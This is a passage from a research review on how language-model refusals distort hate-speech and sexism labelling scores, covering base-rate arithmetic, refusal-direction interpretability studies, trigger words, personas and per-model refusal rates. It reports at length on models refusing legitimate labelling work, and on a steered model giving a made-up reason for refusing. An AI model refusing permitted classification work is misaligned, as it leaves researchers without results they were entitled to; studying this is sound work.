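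GPT-5's refusal rate was highest for posts that are not hateful, in which the text and the image each look hateful alone but are benign together. It refused about two thirds of these. One example jokes about Black people who let their white friends say a racial slur. Among all posts with hateful text, GPT-5 refused 49% of those that were not hateful as a whole and 36% of those that were. So among these posts, a refusal was weak evidence that the post as a whole was *not* hateful.

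GPT-5's refusals mostly depended on whether a post contained hateful material, but the correct label depends on whether the post uses that material or only mentions it.

Sun and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 often refused hateful posts to avoid "generating hate speech", although the task was only to detect it. When they presented the task as a courtroom debate, with the model as judge, refusals fell from 261 to 77. Many of the original refusals therefore depended on how the request was framed as well as on the post.

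### Why the same refusal can mean different things on different data

A refusal can be real evidence of sexism and still be a poor label, because p depends on how common sexist posts are. Let b be the base rate, the share of all posts that are sexist. Let u be the share of sexist posts that the model refuses, and v the share of other posts that it refuses. Then:

p = bu / (bu + (1 − b)v)

The numerator is the share of all posts that are both sexist and refused, and the denominator is the share of all posts that are refused. In the invented test of 1,000 posts used earlier, the model refused 80 of the 250 sexist posts (32%) and 60 of the 750 others (8%). With a base rate of 25%, p is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.06), or 57%.

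Now suppose the same model, with the same refusal rates, labels 10,000 posts of which only 5% are sexist. It refuses 160 of the 500 sexist posts and 760 of the 9,500 others, so p falls to 17%. The model is still four times as likely to refuse a sexist post as a non-sexist one, but non-sexist posts are now so numerous that they make up most of the refusals.

| Share of posts that are sexist | p, with refusal rates of 32% and 8% | How many times higher the refusal rate for sexist posts must be for p to exceed 50% |
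|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 1 |
| 25% | 57% | 3 |
| 5% | 17% | 19 |
| 1% | 4% | 99 |

The last column comes from rearranging the formula to find when p exceeds one half, which requires u/v to be greater than (1 − b)/b. Below that ratio, recording refusals as "sexist" gives more wrong labels than right ones, though with p at 17%, doing so would still raise F1 if it was below about 0.35.

Test sets usually contain far more sexism than ordinary social media. A researcher who validates the refusal-as-sexist rule on EDOS, where 24% of posts are sexist, could find that most of its labels are right, then get mostly wrong labels from the same model on a random sample of posts.

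A measure of over-representation won't reveal the problem. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models asked to detoxify hate speech, divides a category's share of the false refusals by its share of the dataset. A ratio above 1 means the category is over-represented. For sexist posts in the example above, the same calculation gives 2.3 when the base rate is 25% and 3.5 when it is 5%, even though a refusal is a less reliable "sexist" label at the lower base rate.

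The refusal rates may also change. If GPT-5's overall rates of 33% for hateful posts and 15% for non-hateful posts held at a base rate of 5%, p would be about 10%. But Sun and colleagues deliberately filled their dataset with difficult posts, many of them with AI-written captions. Everyday harmless posts are more often plainly harmless, and GPT-5 refused only 0.3% of that type. If every non-hateful post were plainly harmless and the rate for hateful posts stayed at 33%, p would be about 86%. Real data will fall between these cases, depending on how many harmless posts quote, discuss or joke about hateful material. The only reliable way to find p for a new collection is to have people label a sample of the refused posts.

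### What happens inside the model

Even a high p would not show that the model had detected the sexism. Researchers can look for more direct evidence in models whose internal workings they can inspect.

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) in a prompt as a long list of numbers, which its layers update one after another. Researchers can average these lists over many harmful requests and subtract the average over many harmless ones to get what is called a direction. Adding this direction to the lists while the model runs shifts them towards values typical of harmful requests.

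*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) identified a direction in the internal activations of each of 13 open chat models that controls refusal. The models normally answered harmless instructions, but refused them when the researchers added this direction. With it added, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The added direction caused the refusal, so the refusal gave no information about the request.

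The added direction in that experiment may have triggered the refusal directly, or it may have made the model treat yoga as harmful and therefore refuse. Under the second explanation, a refusal would still reflect a judgement, though a mistaken one.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model represents a request's harmfulness separately from its own refusal. They compared the model's internal states at two points: the last token of the user's instruction, and the end of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn. At the first point, the states for harmless requests that the model went on to refuse resembled those for harmless requests it answered. At the second, they resembled the states for harmful requests it refused. The researchers concluded that a model can internally represent a request as harmless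 and refuse it anyway.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that the model might instead be changing its assessment of harm between the two points. To test this, they took a harmfulness direction from the earlier point and a refusal direction from the later one. They then gave the model a user's request, such as making a cake, and told it to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. The model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1, where 1 means they are the same and 0 means they are at right angles.

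The harmfulness direction also seemed to vary with the kind of harm, while the refusal direction was more consistent. If that holds generally, the refusal direction carries little information about which harm is involved. A refusal would not distinguish a sexist post from a racist one, and a test with only the labels "sexist" and "not sexist" needs that distinction.

These experiments measured the harmfulness of requests, though, not the sexism of quoted posts. A model could represent a labelling request as harmless and the post as sexist, so the findings do not rule out a judgement about the post. They do show that a refusal alone does not establish that the model found something harmful.

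#### Later evidence

Work from 2026 mostly supports the separation but suggests it is less clear-cut. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found separate harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families. In Llama-3.1-8B the two were closely aligned in the middle layers and diverged in the late ones, so they are related but not identical. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that refusal mainly follows harm rather than alarming words, although the model it tested refused 59% of harmless prompts with alarming words, compared with 8% of plain ones. Those refusals of harmless prompts are the more relevant result for labelling research, because a request to label a sexist post is also a harmless prompt with alarming words in it.

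The experiment closest to a labelling test comes from Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B legitimate tasks on sensitive text, such as analysing the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" or translating a question about chlorine gas, and compared its false refusals with its refusals of harmful requests. In the model's internal representations, the directions for the two kinds of refusal overlapped only partly, with a cosine similarity of 0.41, and the direction for false refusals differed from task to task. Refused sentiment requests were represented more like the sentiment requests the model answered than like the harmful requests it refused.

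This is evidence against treating a refusal to label text as the model's usual response to hateful content. But the study tested only one fairly small model and did not include sexism detection. A simple classifier could distinguish the two kinds of refusal from the first layer onward, but Maskey and colleagues warned that it may only have picked up differences in wording between the datasets.

Refusals given for different reasons also differ inside the model. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated activation directions for 11 sets of prompts that models should refuse or tend to refuse. In Gemma-2-9B, the similarity between pairs of directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost unrelated. Refusals on safety grounds, including those about hate speech, grouped together, apart from refusals caused by missing information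 or a lack of ability. Adding any of the directions increased refusals by about the same amount, but the kind of refusal depended on which direction was added. A rule that gives "I need more context" and "I can't engage with hateful content" the same label groups together replies that appear to have different internal causes.

#### Looking for the missing label

Similar methods might recover the label that a refusal leaves out. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that ignores the model's reply and classifies a request by whether the model's internal state is closer to its states for harmful requests or for harmless ones. It worked particularly well on harmless requests that the model had refused. To test for sexism, a researcher could separately average the internal states for posts the model labelled "sexist" and posts it labelled "not sexist", then check which average each refused post's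 state is closer to. The researcher would first have to confirm that the method predicts the model's labels on posts it did answer. Even then, the refused posts might differ too much from the answered ones for the method to work.

None of this is possible with a closed model such as GPT-5, because outsiders can see only its replies. Refusal rates are no substitute, because they cannot show whether a model's internal representation of harm has changed or only how the model uses it (*Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, 2026).

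### When a refusal does state a label

Some refusals include a label. If a model replies "I can't help with this, because the post is sexist", the reply can be recorded as "sexist" without assuming anything about what triggers the model's safeguards. Ignoring the reply would discard an explicit label.

The difficulty is deciding which replies qualify. Researchers have long sorted refusals by their wording. In 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) included a rubric that asked whether a refusal gave reasons or mentioned safety, laws or policies. A sexism test needs a narrower question: does the reply say whether *this post* is sexist? Researchers could record the refusal and the stated label separately, as in these invented replies:

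| Reply | Type of reply | Stated label |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with this. The post demeans women for being women." | Partial refusal | Sexist |
| "I'd rather not rate this, but it criticises sexism and isn't sexist itself." | Partial refusal | Not sexist |
| "I can't engage with hateful or offensive content." | Refusal | None |
| "I can't take part in spreading sexism." | Refusal | None |
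| "I can't tell without more context." | Refusal | None |
| "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that." | Refusal | None |

The reply about demeaning women never uses the word "sexist", but it matches the EDOS definition of sexism closely enough to count. The "hateful or offensive" reply does not count, because a post can be offensive without being sexist. The reply about spreading sexism is the hardest to code. It mentions sexism, but it describes the task as the model interpreted it, and the model might give the same reply to a post that quotes a sexist remark to condemn it. A keyword search for "sexist" or "sexism" would misclassify several of these replies.

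Coders need to record replies that say a post is not sexist as well as replies that say it is. If they record only the second kind, they will add true and false positives but no negatives, which biases the results towards the sexist class. Hiding the correct label from coders also helps, because an ambiguous reply is easy to read as "sexist" when the post obviously is.

Suppose that 35 of the 140 refusals in the invented test say that the post is sexist, and that 28 of those posts are. Scoring these 35 refusals as "sexist" labels adds 28 true positives and 7 false positives, and raises coverage from 86% to 89.5%. Dropping the other 105 refusals then gives an F1 of 0.749, compared with 0.725 for dropping all 140. The researcher still needs a rule for the 105.

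In the yoga example, researchers made Gemma claim that yoga was dangerous by altering its internal state, so the reason a model gives for refusing can be made up. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) codes whether replies to harmful requests explicitly acknowledge the harm. It similarly uses the code only to describe the reply, not to infer what the model recognised internally.

Uncertainty about whether a model's stated reason for refusing is the real one matters less for scoring than for explaining why the model refused. A sexism test doesn't check why a model answers "1" (sexist), and some of those answers may also be reactions to a single word. If a model refuses to classify a harmless post and calls it sexist, the refusal should count as a false positive, just as a "1" would.

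## Which topics and words make models refuse to label a text?

If a single slur triggers most of a model's refusals, the share of refused posts that are sexist depends on who uses the slur and why. Researchers have studied whether refusals depend on swear words, the group a post is about, how toxic the post is, and its language. But most of their evidence comes from requests to rewrite or reply to hateful posts, and much less from requests to label them.

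### Sixteen models and five kinds of invalid answer

*Please note that I'm just an AI* (Dönmez, Vu and Falenska, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence on labelling. The researchers asked 16 models whether posts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus were offensive, which is a broader question than whether they were sexist. The hate speech set had 2,407 offensive posts and 1,940 others. A second set, with 95 offensive posts and 87 others, covered microaggressions, which are subtle or indirect slights. The researchers left out posts that people had labelled "maybe offensive".

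Fourteen of the models were open ones, and the other two were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Each model received every post in three prompt templates. One asked for "Yes" or "No", another also asked for a brief explanation, and another told the model to begin with "Yes, because" or "No, because". A script looked for set phrases in the replies and turned them into labels. The researchers sorted the remaining replies, the invalid answers, into five kinds:

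- Yes and no: the reply contains both labels.
- Refusal: for example, "I cannot answer this question as it contains profanity and is offensive."
- Input repetition: the model repeats the post or the prompt.
- Hypothetical: the model objects that the post is not real.
- Rest: anything else, such as an empty reply, or a reply that continues the post by chatting about basketball.

The example of a refusal may itself contain the label "offensive", if "it" means the post and not the question.

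Llama2-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters, gave invalid answers to nearly 80% of the requests. It refused about 48% on average, ranging from 34% to 63% depending on the template, and repeated the input in about another 10%. No other model refused nearly as often. Falcon-40B refused about 5% on average and never refused on some templates. The 7-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 2 refused only a few requests, so neither model family nor size predicts how often a model refuses. Two of the small Dolly models also gave many invalid answers, but Dolly models typically failed by answering both yes and no, which has nothing to do with caution.

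GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each failed to label just one post. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it was a request for "the content of the tweet", and the model's reply was that it could not assess a post without knowing its content. For GPT-4, it was a joke with no punchline, which the model's reply described as incomplete. Dönmez and colleagues thought this was fair. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the rates are out of date, but failures can affect newer models' scores in the same way.

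### A low score with mostly correct labels

Llama2-13B had an F1 of 0.16 on the hate speech set, the worst of the 16 models. A program that called every post offensive would have scored 0.55. However, the detailed results don't support the conclusion that Llama2-13B could not recognise offensive speech.

The 0.16 is a micro-average, which pools the counts for all outcomes, and here it equals the share of all posts that the model labelled correctly. An invalid answer therefore costs as much as a wrong label, as it does for accuracy under the refusal-as-error rule. The published precision and recall make it possible to work out how often the model gave a label and how often that label was right:

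| Template | Posts given a label | Labels that were right | Posts labelled correctly, out of all posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 11% | 78% | 8% |
| Yes or no, with an explanation | 20% | 79% | 16% |
| "Yes, because" or "No, because" | 32% | 75% | 24% |
| All three | 21% | 77% | 16% |

When Llama2-13B gave a label, it was right more than three times out of four. Its score is low because it labelled only about a fifth of the posts. Those may have been the easier ones, so the model might have done worse on the rest.

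Llama2-7B, by contrast, labelled almost every post when the template asked for an explanation, but it called almost all of them "not offensive" and caught only about 0.1% of the offensive ones. It was right on about 45% of all posts because roughly that share were not offensive. Its labels were nearly useless, yet it scores higher on this measure than Llama2-13B, which was right on 16%.

Llama2-13B was also almost equally likely to give an invalid answer whether or not a post was offensive. It failed to label about 80% of the offensive posts and 78% of the others, so 56% of the posts it failed to label were offensive, compared with 55% of the whole set. Recording every invalid answer as "offensive" would still have raised F1 for the offensive class from 0.26 to 0.73, only slightly above the 0.71 that a program gets by always answering "offensive".

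This calculation covers all invalid answers. Refusals alone could have been more informative, but Dönmez and colleagues did not report them separately for offensive and non-offensive posts.

### Swear words can trigger a refusal or a label

To look for triggers, Dönmez and colleagues combined the two sets and separated out 1,522 posts that contained a word from a list of profanities. From the remaining posts, they took 1,043 that contained words associated with stereotypes. Llama2-13B gave even more invalid answers than usual on the profane posts, and the only label it gave them was "offensive". But it also failed to label many posts without profanity, so profanity cannot be the only cause.

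Other models reacted to swearing with a label instead of a refusal. When the Falcon models labelled a profane post, they nearly always called it offensive. The GPT models called profane posts offensive more often than the human annotators did, and missed some of the offensive posts that relied on stereotypes.

Later work tests this more directly by changing only the swear words. *Profanity as a cue* (Ye, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested several open models on HateCheck, a set of short sentences written to test hate speech detectors. It masked swear words in some sentences and added them to others. The models got many more profane but non-hateful sentences, like "The fucking train is late again", right once the swear word was masked. Adding a swear word to a harmless sentence greatly reduced accuracy, and the drop tended to be larger for larger models.

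Masking also made the models miss more of the hateful sentences that had contained profanity. That result is harder to interpret because removing a slur can remove the hate too, as Ye and colleagues acknowledged. The harmless sentences are better evidence, since ending a sentence with a general swear word does not make the sentence hateful.

The experiment's prompt told the models not to refuse, so the results measure wrong labels rather than refusals. They are still relevant to the rule that counts a refusal as "sexist". A model that is oversensitive to swearing will wrongly flag some harmless profane posts. If it also refuses to label others because of the swearing, counting those refusals as "sexist" adds more false positives.

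### What models refuse to rewrite

The fullest evidence on which topics trigger refusals comes from a rewriting task. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* tested nine models on toxic posts from three English datasets, with the instruction to "Detoxify the text while preserving the original meaning." Refusal rates ranged from about 3% to 32%, including partial refusals, in which the model rewrote the post but added moral advice. Another model, Microsoft's Phi-4, identified the refusals and agreed with a human annotator on about 84% of a checked sample.

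The highest rates came from HateXplain, a dataset with many words for social groups. Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, refused 32.5% of its posts. For each topic, the researchers calculated how over-represented it was among the refusals, with 1 as its normal share:

| Topic of the post | Average ratio |
|---|---|
| Nationality | 1.63 |
| Religion | 1.49 |
| Political ideology | 1.36 |
| Ability | 0.99 |
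| Body type | 0.96 |
| Gender and sex | 0.81 |

Models over-refused posts about gender and sex less than posts on any other topic. If the same pattern held for labelling, a sexism test would produce fewer refusals than a test on religious or ethnic hatred. But posts about gender and sex are not necessarily sexist, and the average over nine models can be low even if one of them often refuses misogynistic posts.

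The refused posts usually had higher toxicity scores than the average for their dataset. Swear words appeared in about 60% of the refused posts in one dataset, 50% in another and only 20% in HateXplain. The researchers concluded that swearing mattered less than the toxicity of the meaning. The 20% figure shows that models often refuse posts without swear words, but judging the effect of swearing would also require knowing how common swear words are in the posts the models agreed to rewrite. Sentence length and grammatical complexity made little consistent difference.

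#### Differences between languages

Five of the models also rewrote posts in French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Korean. Spanish had the highest refusal rates, above 40% for Google's Gemma 2 9B, while GPT-4o mini refused only 0.44% of the Chinese posts. Each language came from a different dataset, so differences between the posts may explain some of the gap. The researchers also suspected that low rates in Chinese meant the models were failing to notice the abuse.

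Another of their experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of language. They translated the English HateXplain posts into Chinese, had GPT-4o mini rewrite them, and translated the results back. The refusal rate fell from 11.78% to 1.09%. The posts were the same apart from the translation, so their topics cannot explain the drop. Translation may have softened the wording, though, and a softer post would trigger fewer refusals in any language.

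If translation removes an insult from a post, that is a bigger problem for labelling than for rewriting. Someone who wants a polite version of the post may not mind losing the insult, but in a sexism test the insult may be the reason for the label. A researcher who translates posts to avoid refusals should check that people would still give the translated posts the same labels.

### The same content in a different task

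A model may readily label a post but refuse to write something else about it. Guo and colleagues found that Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, declined to argue that sexist posts were not sexist. Claude 2 was refusing to defend sexism, so the finding doesn't show whether it would have labelled the posts.

*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) examines requests to generate text about different groups. Models complied most often when the group was men or women, and nearly all models complied least often when it was transgender men or women. This fits the low ratio for gender in the rewriting study, but also suggests that a single figure for "gender" can be misleading. In a sexism test, models might refuse posts that also attack a woman's race or religion more often than other posts. According to *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), unequal refusals also distort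 bias audits, because many tools count a refusal as a pass, which makes the group with more refusals look better treated.

Studies that hold the content fixed show most clearly how much the task matters. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) combined 1,357 AI-written harmful texts with nine ordinary tasks, such as translating, summarising or explaining a text. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and used OpenAI's moderation tool to decide whether each output was harmful. On average, translation produced harmful output for 51% of the texts, explanation for 35%, and writing new posts on the same topic for 7%.

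Texts with graphic violence led to harmful output in an average of 4.8 of the nine tasks, compared with 0.9 for hateful texts. The study didn't count refusals, so this difference might mean that models refuse hateful texts more often, or that they tone them down in tasks such as translation.

The same measure would not work for labelling, because the label "hateful" and the reply "I can't help with that" are both harmless. Chu and colleagues also treat a completed translation of hateful material as a safety failure and want models to stop when they encounter harmful content in an ordinary task, whereas someone running a sexism test wants the model to label the text. Training a model to stop in these cases could make it refuse more labelling requests, unless the training also taught it to recognise them as legitimate.

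#### A model that reacted to gendered slurs

*Think Like a Person Before Responding* (Ngueajio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2025) asked three models to write replies opposing hate speech, including 2,000 posts from HatEval, a Twitter dataset on hatred of women and immigrants. Only Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, refused any of the HatEval posts. It was particularly sensitive to gendered slurs, which sometimes also led it to write as the victim of the abuse instead of as someone answering it.

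Command R7B refused 0.9% of the posts (about 18) with a plain prompt, and 0.05% (about one) and 0.1% (about two) with prompts that gave it the persona of a charity worker. The slurs may well have caused these refusals, but the model replied to nearly all of the posts, and 21 refusals are too few to estimate how often a given slur triggers one.

#### One model, four rates

GPT-4o mini appears in several of these studies, and its results show how little a refusal rate from one task reveals about another:

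| What GPT-4o mini had to do | Source | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Label memes as hateful or not | Selvanayagam and Kurti | 30% |
| Rewrite English hate speech politely | *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* | 11.78% |
| Name the patterns in misogynous posts | Muti and colleagues | 0% |
| Write replies opposing hate speech | Ngueajio and colleagues | 0% |

The studies used different material and defined refusal differently, so the table can't be used to rank the tasks by refusal rate. Labelling has both the highest rate and one of the two lowest. The misogyny study alone would have led a researcher to expect no refusals on the memes.

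### Do models refuse explicit sexism more often than subtle sexism?

If slurs trigger refusals, refusals should be more common for openly sexist posts, and for harmless posts that quote abuse to report or oppose it, than for subtly sexist posts. No published study appears to have tested this directly by giving a model explicit and subtle sexist posts with the same labelling prompt and comparing refusal rates.

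A result from Guo and colleagues is weak evidence that gendered slurs can make a model refuse. They asked eight models whether posts from the subtler EDOS categories were sexist. Llama 2 was right on 58.6% of the posts with casual gendered slurs, and on 64% to 69% of the posts in each of the other subtle categories. For several other models, including GPT-3.5, the slur category was the easiest. Llama 2 may have scored lower on slurs because it refused to label some of those posts, or because it labelled casual swearing as not sexist. The researchers did not report refusals, so there is no way to tell.

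Tests on implicit misogyny give mixed support to the explanation that slurs trigger refusals. In a 2024 experiment by Muti and colleagues, Llama3-8B labelled every slur-free English message when given a plain prompt with no examples, as that explanation predicts. But it often gave no label when it had to explain the messages first.

The 2025 follow-up by Muti and colleagues is the closest thing to a direct test, and it counts against the idea that models readily classify subtly sexist posts. It again used English posts without explicit keywords, but this time the models also had to quote the words that showed each pattern of misogyny. The researchers could extract no usable answer from Llama 2 for 59% of the English posts and 12% of the Italian ones, and they attributed this mainly to frequent refusals. For Llama 3.1 the figures were 13% and 9%, though these may include formatting mistakes.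 Without a matching set of explicit posts, we can't tell whether Llama 2 would have refused even more of those.

The slur explanation also only partly fits GPT-5's refusals in the study by Sun and colleagues. The refusal rate was highest for harmless posts with hateful material in both the text and the image, but the model also refused about a third of the posts that only implied hate.

Researchers could directly test whether slurs lead to refusals by taking posts with known labels, masking the slurs as Ye and colleagues did, and counting refusals with and without the masking. The prompt should not forbid refusing. They would also need posts that oppose sexism. *Online Anti-sexist Speech* (Dutta and Banducci, 2025) used a suitable mix of sexist, anti-sexist and neutral tweets about British politics, which five models classified.

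The answer matters because clustered refusals would change which posts a score covers. In another invented test, 200 of 800 posts are sexist, half of them explicit and half subtle. The model catches 95% of the explicit posts and 60% of the subtle ones. Of the 600 harmless posts, 50 quote abuse, and the model wrongly flags half of those and 4% of the others. Now suppose it refuses 40 of the explicit sexist posts and 20 of the posts that quote abuse, and performs as before on the rest:

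| Treatment of the 60 refusals | Sexist posts caught | Harmless posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None needed: the model answers everything | 77.5% | 7.8% |
| Refusal-as-sexist | 78.5% | 9.5% |
| Refusal-as-not-sexist | 58.5% | 6.2% |
| Drop | 73.1% | 6.4% |

Dropping refused posts removes sexist posts that are easy for the model to classify and harmless posts that are hard for it, so the score understates how well the model catches sexism and overstates how well it leaves harmless posts alone. Counting refusals as "sexist" gets close to the true recall here, but it also flags every refused post that quotes abuse, including posts by women describing what someone had called them.

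## How do the prompt, the persona and the model change refusal rates?

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues asked 16 models whether texts were offensive. Given the same texts and prompts, one model refused 87% of the requests and another refused none. The researchers also varied the task, the persona and the wording, so we can compare how much each choice matters.

### Sixteen models and three tasks

The tests used open models from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models labeled texts for offensiveness in one task and for politeness in another. The third task was logical inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. It served as a comparison because it gives a model little reason to refuse.

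Most prompts named one of 15 personas, defined by gender, race, religion or disability, such as "a woman" or "a Muslim person". Each prompt had nine versions, which combined three phrasings with three answer formats. The open format did not restrict the model's reply. The second format added "Only answer with the label", and the third also told the model it had to pick one of the options.

Testing every text with every persona and prompt version would take 135 requests per text. The researchers instead drew ten random combinations for each text, which gave each model 47,010 requests for offensiveness, 50,000 for politeness and 30,000 for inference. Because the combinations were random, no persona should have received much nastier texts than the others.

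On average, the models refused 14.68% of the offensiveness requests, 5.64% of the politeness requests and 1.37% of the inference requests. The averages hide very large differences between models:

| Model | Offensiveness refused | Politeness refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 76.54% | 30.08% |
| Llama2-13B | 87.36% | 35.69% |
| Llama3-8B | 23.45% | 1.59% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 6.12% | 0.16% |
| Llama3.2-1B | 1.90% | 0.09% |
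| Llama3.2-3B | 0.10% | 0% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.39% | 0.02% |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 17.27% | 11.86% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.07% | 0.16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-2B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Gemma-7B | 0.19% | 0.03% |
| Gemma2-2B | 2.20% | 0.72% |
| Gemma2-9B | 13.18% | 7.71% |
| Gemma2-27B | 3.80% | 2.02% |

The two Llama 2 models, from 2023, account for 70% of offensiveness refusals. Without them, the average refusal rate falls to 5.1%, and the median model refused about 2%. The Llama 2 models were also the only ones that refused more than 0.2% of the inference requests.

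Refusals became rarer with each new generation of Llama. Between Llama3-8B and Llama3.1-8B, which are the same size, the rate fell from 23% to 6%. Refusals also nearly disappeared in newer Qwen models, but they rose in Gemma, from 0.2% for both first-generation models to 13% for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Size had no consistent effect either. The larger Qwen1.5 model refused far more than the smaller one, but the mid-sized Gemma 2 model refused the most in its generation.

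A low refusal rate on text doesn't guarantee a low rate on images. *VISTA* (2026) tested six models with questions about people in pictures. Alibaba's Qwen2-VL refused between 35% and 51% of the time, depending on the ethnic group of the person shown. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision refused 49% to 65% of the time, while the other four models, including GPT-4o mini, never went above 2.2%. Many of Qwen2-VL's refusals were disclaimers about not judging people by their appearance, an objection that would not apply to most sexist posts.

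### Personas combined with open answers

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues asked the models whether, for instance, a Muslim person would classify a text as offensive, rather than telling them to play that role. The prompts without a persona asked the model to classify the text itself. Adding a persona therefore also changed the task from judging a text to making a prediction about a group of people. A model might refuse to make the prediction because it requires generalising about Muslims, but still label the text when asked to do so directly.

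The table shows refusals on the offensiveness task for four of the models that refused often. The two columns on the right are calculated from the published rates and the number of prompts in each format. "Label only" combines the two formats in which models were asked only for a label.

| Model | Persona, open answer | Persona, label only | No persona, all formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 74% | 94% | 75% |
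| Llama3-8B | 55% | 8% | 9% |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 52% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Gemma2-9B | 40% | 0.2% | 0.03% |

Qwen1.5-32B and Gemma2-9B refused about half of the requests when the prompt included a persona and allowed an open-ended answer. They refused almost none when the prompt had no persona or asked only for a label. The high refusal rates required both a persona and an open-ended answer, so a researcher who tested only one of these changes would misidentify the cause.

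Llama2-13B, by contrast, refused three quarters of the requests even without a persona, and it refused more when told to answer only with a label. Llama2-7B shows the same pattern (61% with open answers, 84% with labels only). This fits an earlier finding by Dönmez and colleagues that Llama2-13B gave a usable label least often when the prompt asked for a bare "Yes" or "No". Asking for only a label therefore reduces refusals in some models and increases them in others. Muti and colleagues found that Llama3-8B refused least with a prompt that asked only for a label, which agrees with the second row.

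Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues measured how often models refused, but not how accurate their labels were, so the labels that models gave when forced to answer could be careful judgements or guesses.

#### Some of the refusals may have been answers

The open-answer figures may overcount refusals. The script counted a reply as a refusal if it began with an entry on a list, which included "No," and "No." along with phrases such as "I cannot". But two of the three persona phrasings ask whether a particular kind of person *would* classify the text in a certain way. The script would have recorded "No, a Christian would not find this offensive" as a refusal, even though it answers the question.

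The researchers' regression, which estimates how each choice changes the odds of a refusal across all tasks and models, gives some reason to suspect that "No" answers were misread as refusals. Telling the model to answer only with the label cut the odds by about 78% with the two "would" questions, but by only about a quarter with the other phrasing, which begins "A {persona} would label this text as" and is much less likely to elicit a "No". Misread answers would produce this pattern, though real refusals could too. Misread answers would also inflate the gap between prompts with and without personas, because the prompts without personas don't contain a "would" question. Adding "You have to pick one" to the label-only instruction made practically no difference with any of the phrasings.

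### Which personas raise refusals?

Averaged over models and tasks, refusal rates were highest for the Black persona (14.67%) and the white persona (12.34%). The transgender woman, Muslim and transgender man personas followed, at a little over 8% each. The rates for the woman persona (4.53%) and the man persona (4.32%) were among the lowest. Refusals are therefore less of a problem for a researcher studying how women and men would label sexist posts than for one comparing racial groups.

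Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues read these differences as signs of bias, with refusals more likely for vulnerable groups. That reading fits badly with the white persona ranking second. A simpler explanation is that some models avoid generalising about any race. Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *'A Woman is More Culturally Knowledgeable than A Man?'*, report refusals for the Black, white and dark-skinned personas on the grounds that the request relies on "harmful stereotypes about race and cultural understanding".

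Kamruzzaman and colleagues gave four models 36 personas and asked whether certain behaviour is socially acceptable in a given country or region. Gemma2-27B refused most often as a transgender man, 53 times on the larger of two datasets, while GPT-4o mini never refused. But refusals were very rare overall. On the smaller dataset, which has about 2,600 stories, no model refused more than 11 times under any persona. One reply they counted as a refusal was "I can't answer that. I don't know much about fancy stuff like traditions", which sounds like a model acting out a persona with little education. It is still an invalid answer, but safety training probably didn't cause it.

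Other studies also find that personas can change refusal rates, but they differ on which personas do. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, found that personas with nearly the same meaning could have different refusal rates, and called the refusals arbitrary. They compared the spread of refusal rates within each of 12 persona categories with the spread among neutral control personas. Refusal rates varied more than among the controls in four categories for GPT-4 and in all 12 for one Mistral model. They also varied more within the race category in six of the seven models, and within the sexuality category in six of the seven.

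*Refusal as Silence* (Luo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that can read images. The model had to classify the person in a picture as male or female. The study kept the picture and task the same and changed only the persona's gender identity in the prompt (male, female, non-binary or transgender). GPT-4V refused significantly more often with the transgender and non-binary personas. Because nothing else changed, the persona must have caused the difference. The effect might not carry over to other tasks, though, because sorting people into two genders conflicts with a non-binary persona in a way that labelling a tweet does not.

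Personas can also reduce refusals. When Ngueajio and colleagues had Command R7B reply to hateful posts as a charity worker, its refusals, already few, almost disappeared. That persona supplied a respectable reason for handling the material, which personas such as "a Black person" or "a man" do not.

#### Have researchers overestimated persona effects?

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found that personas increased refusals in most of their models, yet they also concluded that "persona effects have been overestimated". Both can be true, because the model affected refusal rates most, followed by the task, the persona and the prompt. The researchers measured each effect by how far the refusal rate for a given model, task, persona or prompt version was from the overall average. Earlier studies had often tested personas on one task and a few models, frequently including Llama 2. The large effects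 they found may be real for those models but not hold for others.

However, the ranking depends on which models are tested, and two models with refusal rates near 80% make the choice of model look very important. The ranking also considers each choice separately, so it can't show that Qwen1.5-32B refuses only when a persona is combined with an open answer. For someone using that model, whether refusals are a problem at all depends on the persona.

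### How persona refusals can distort a comparison

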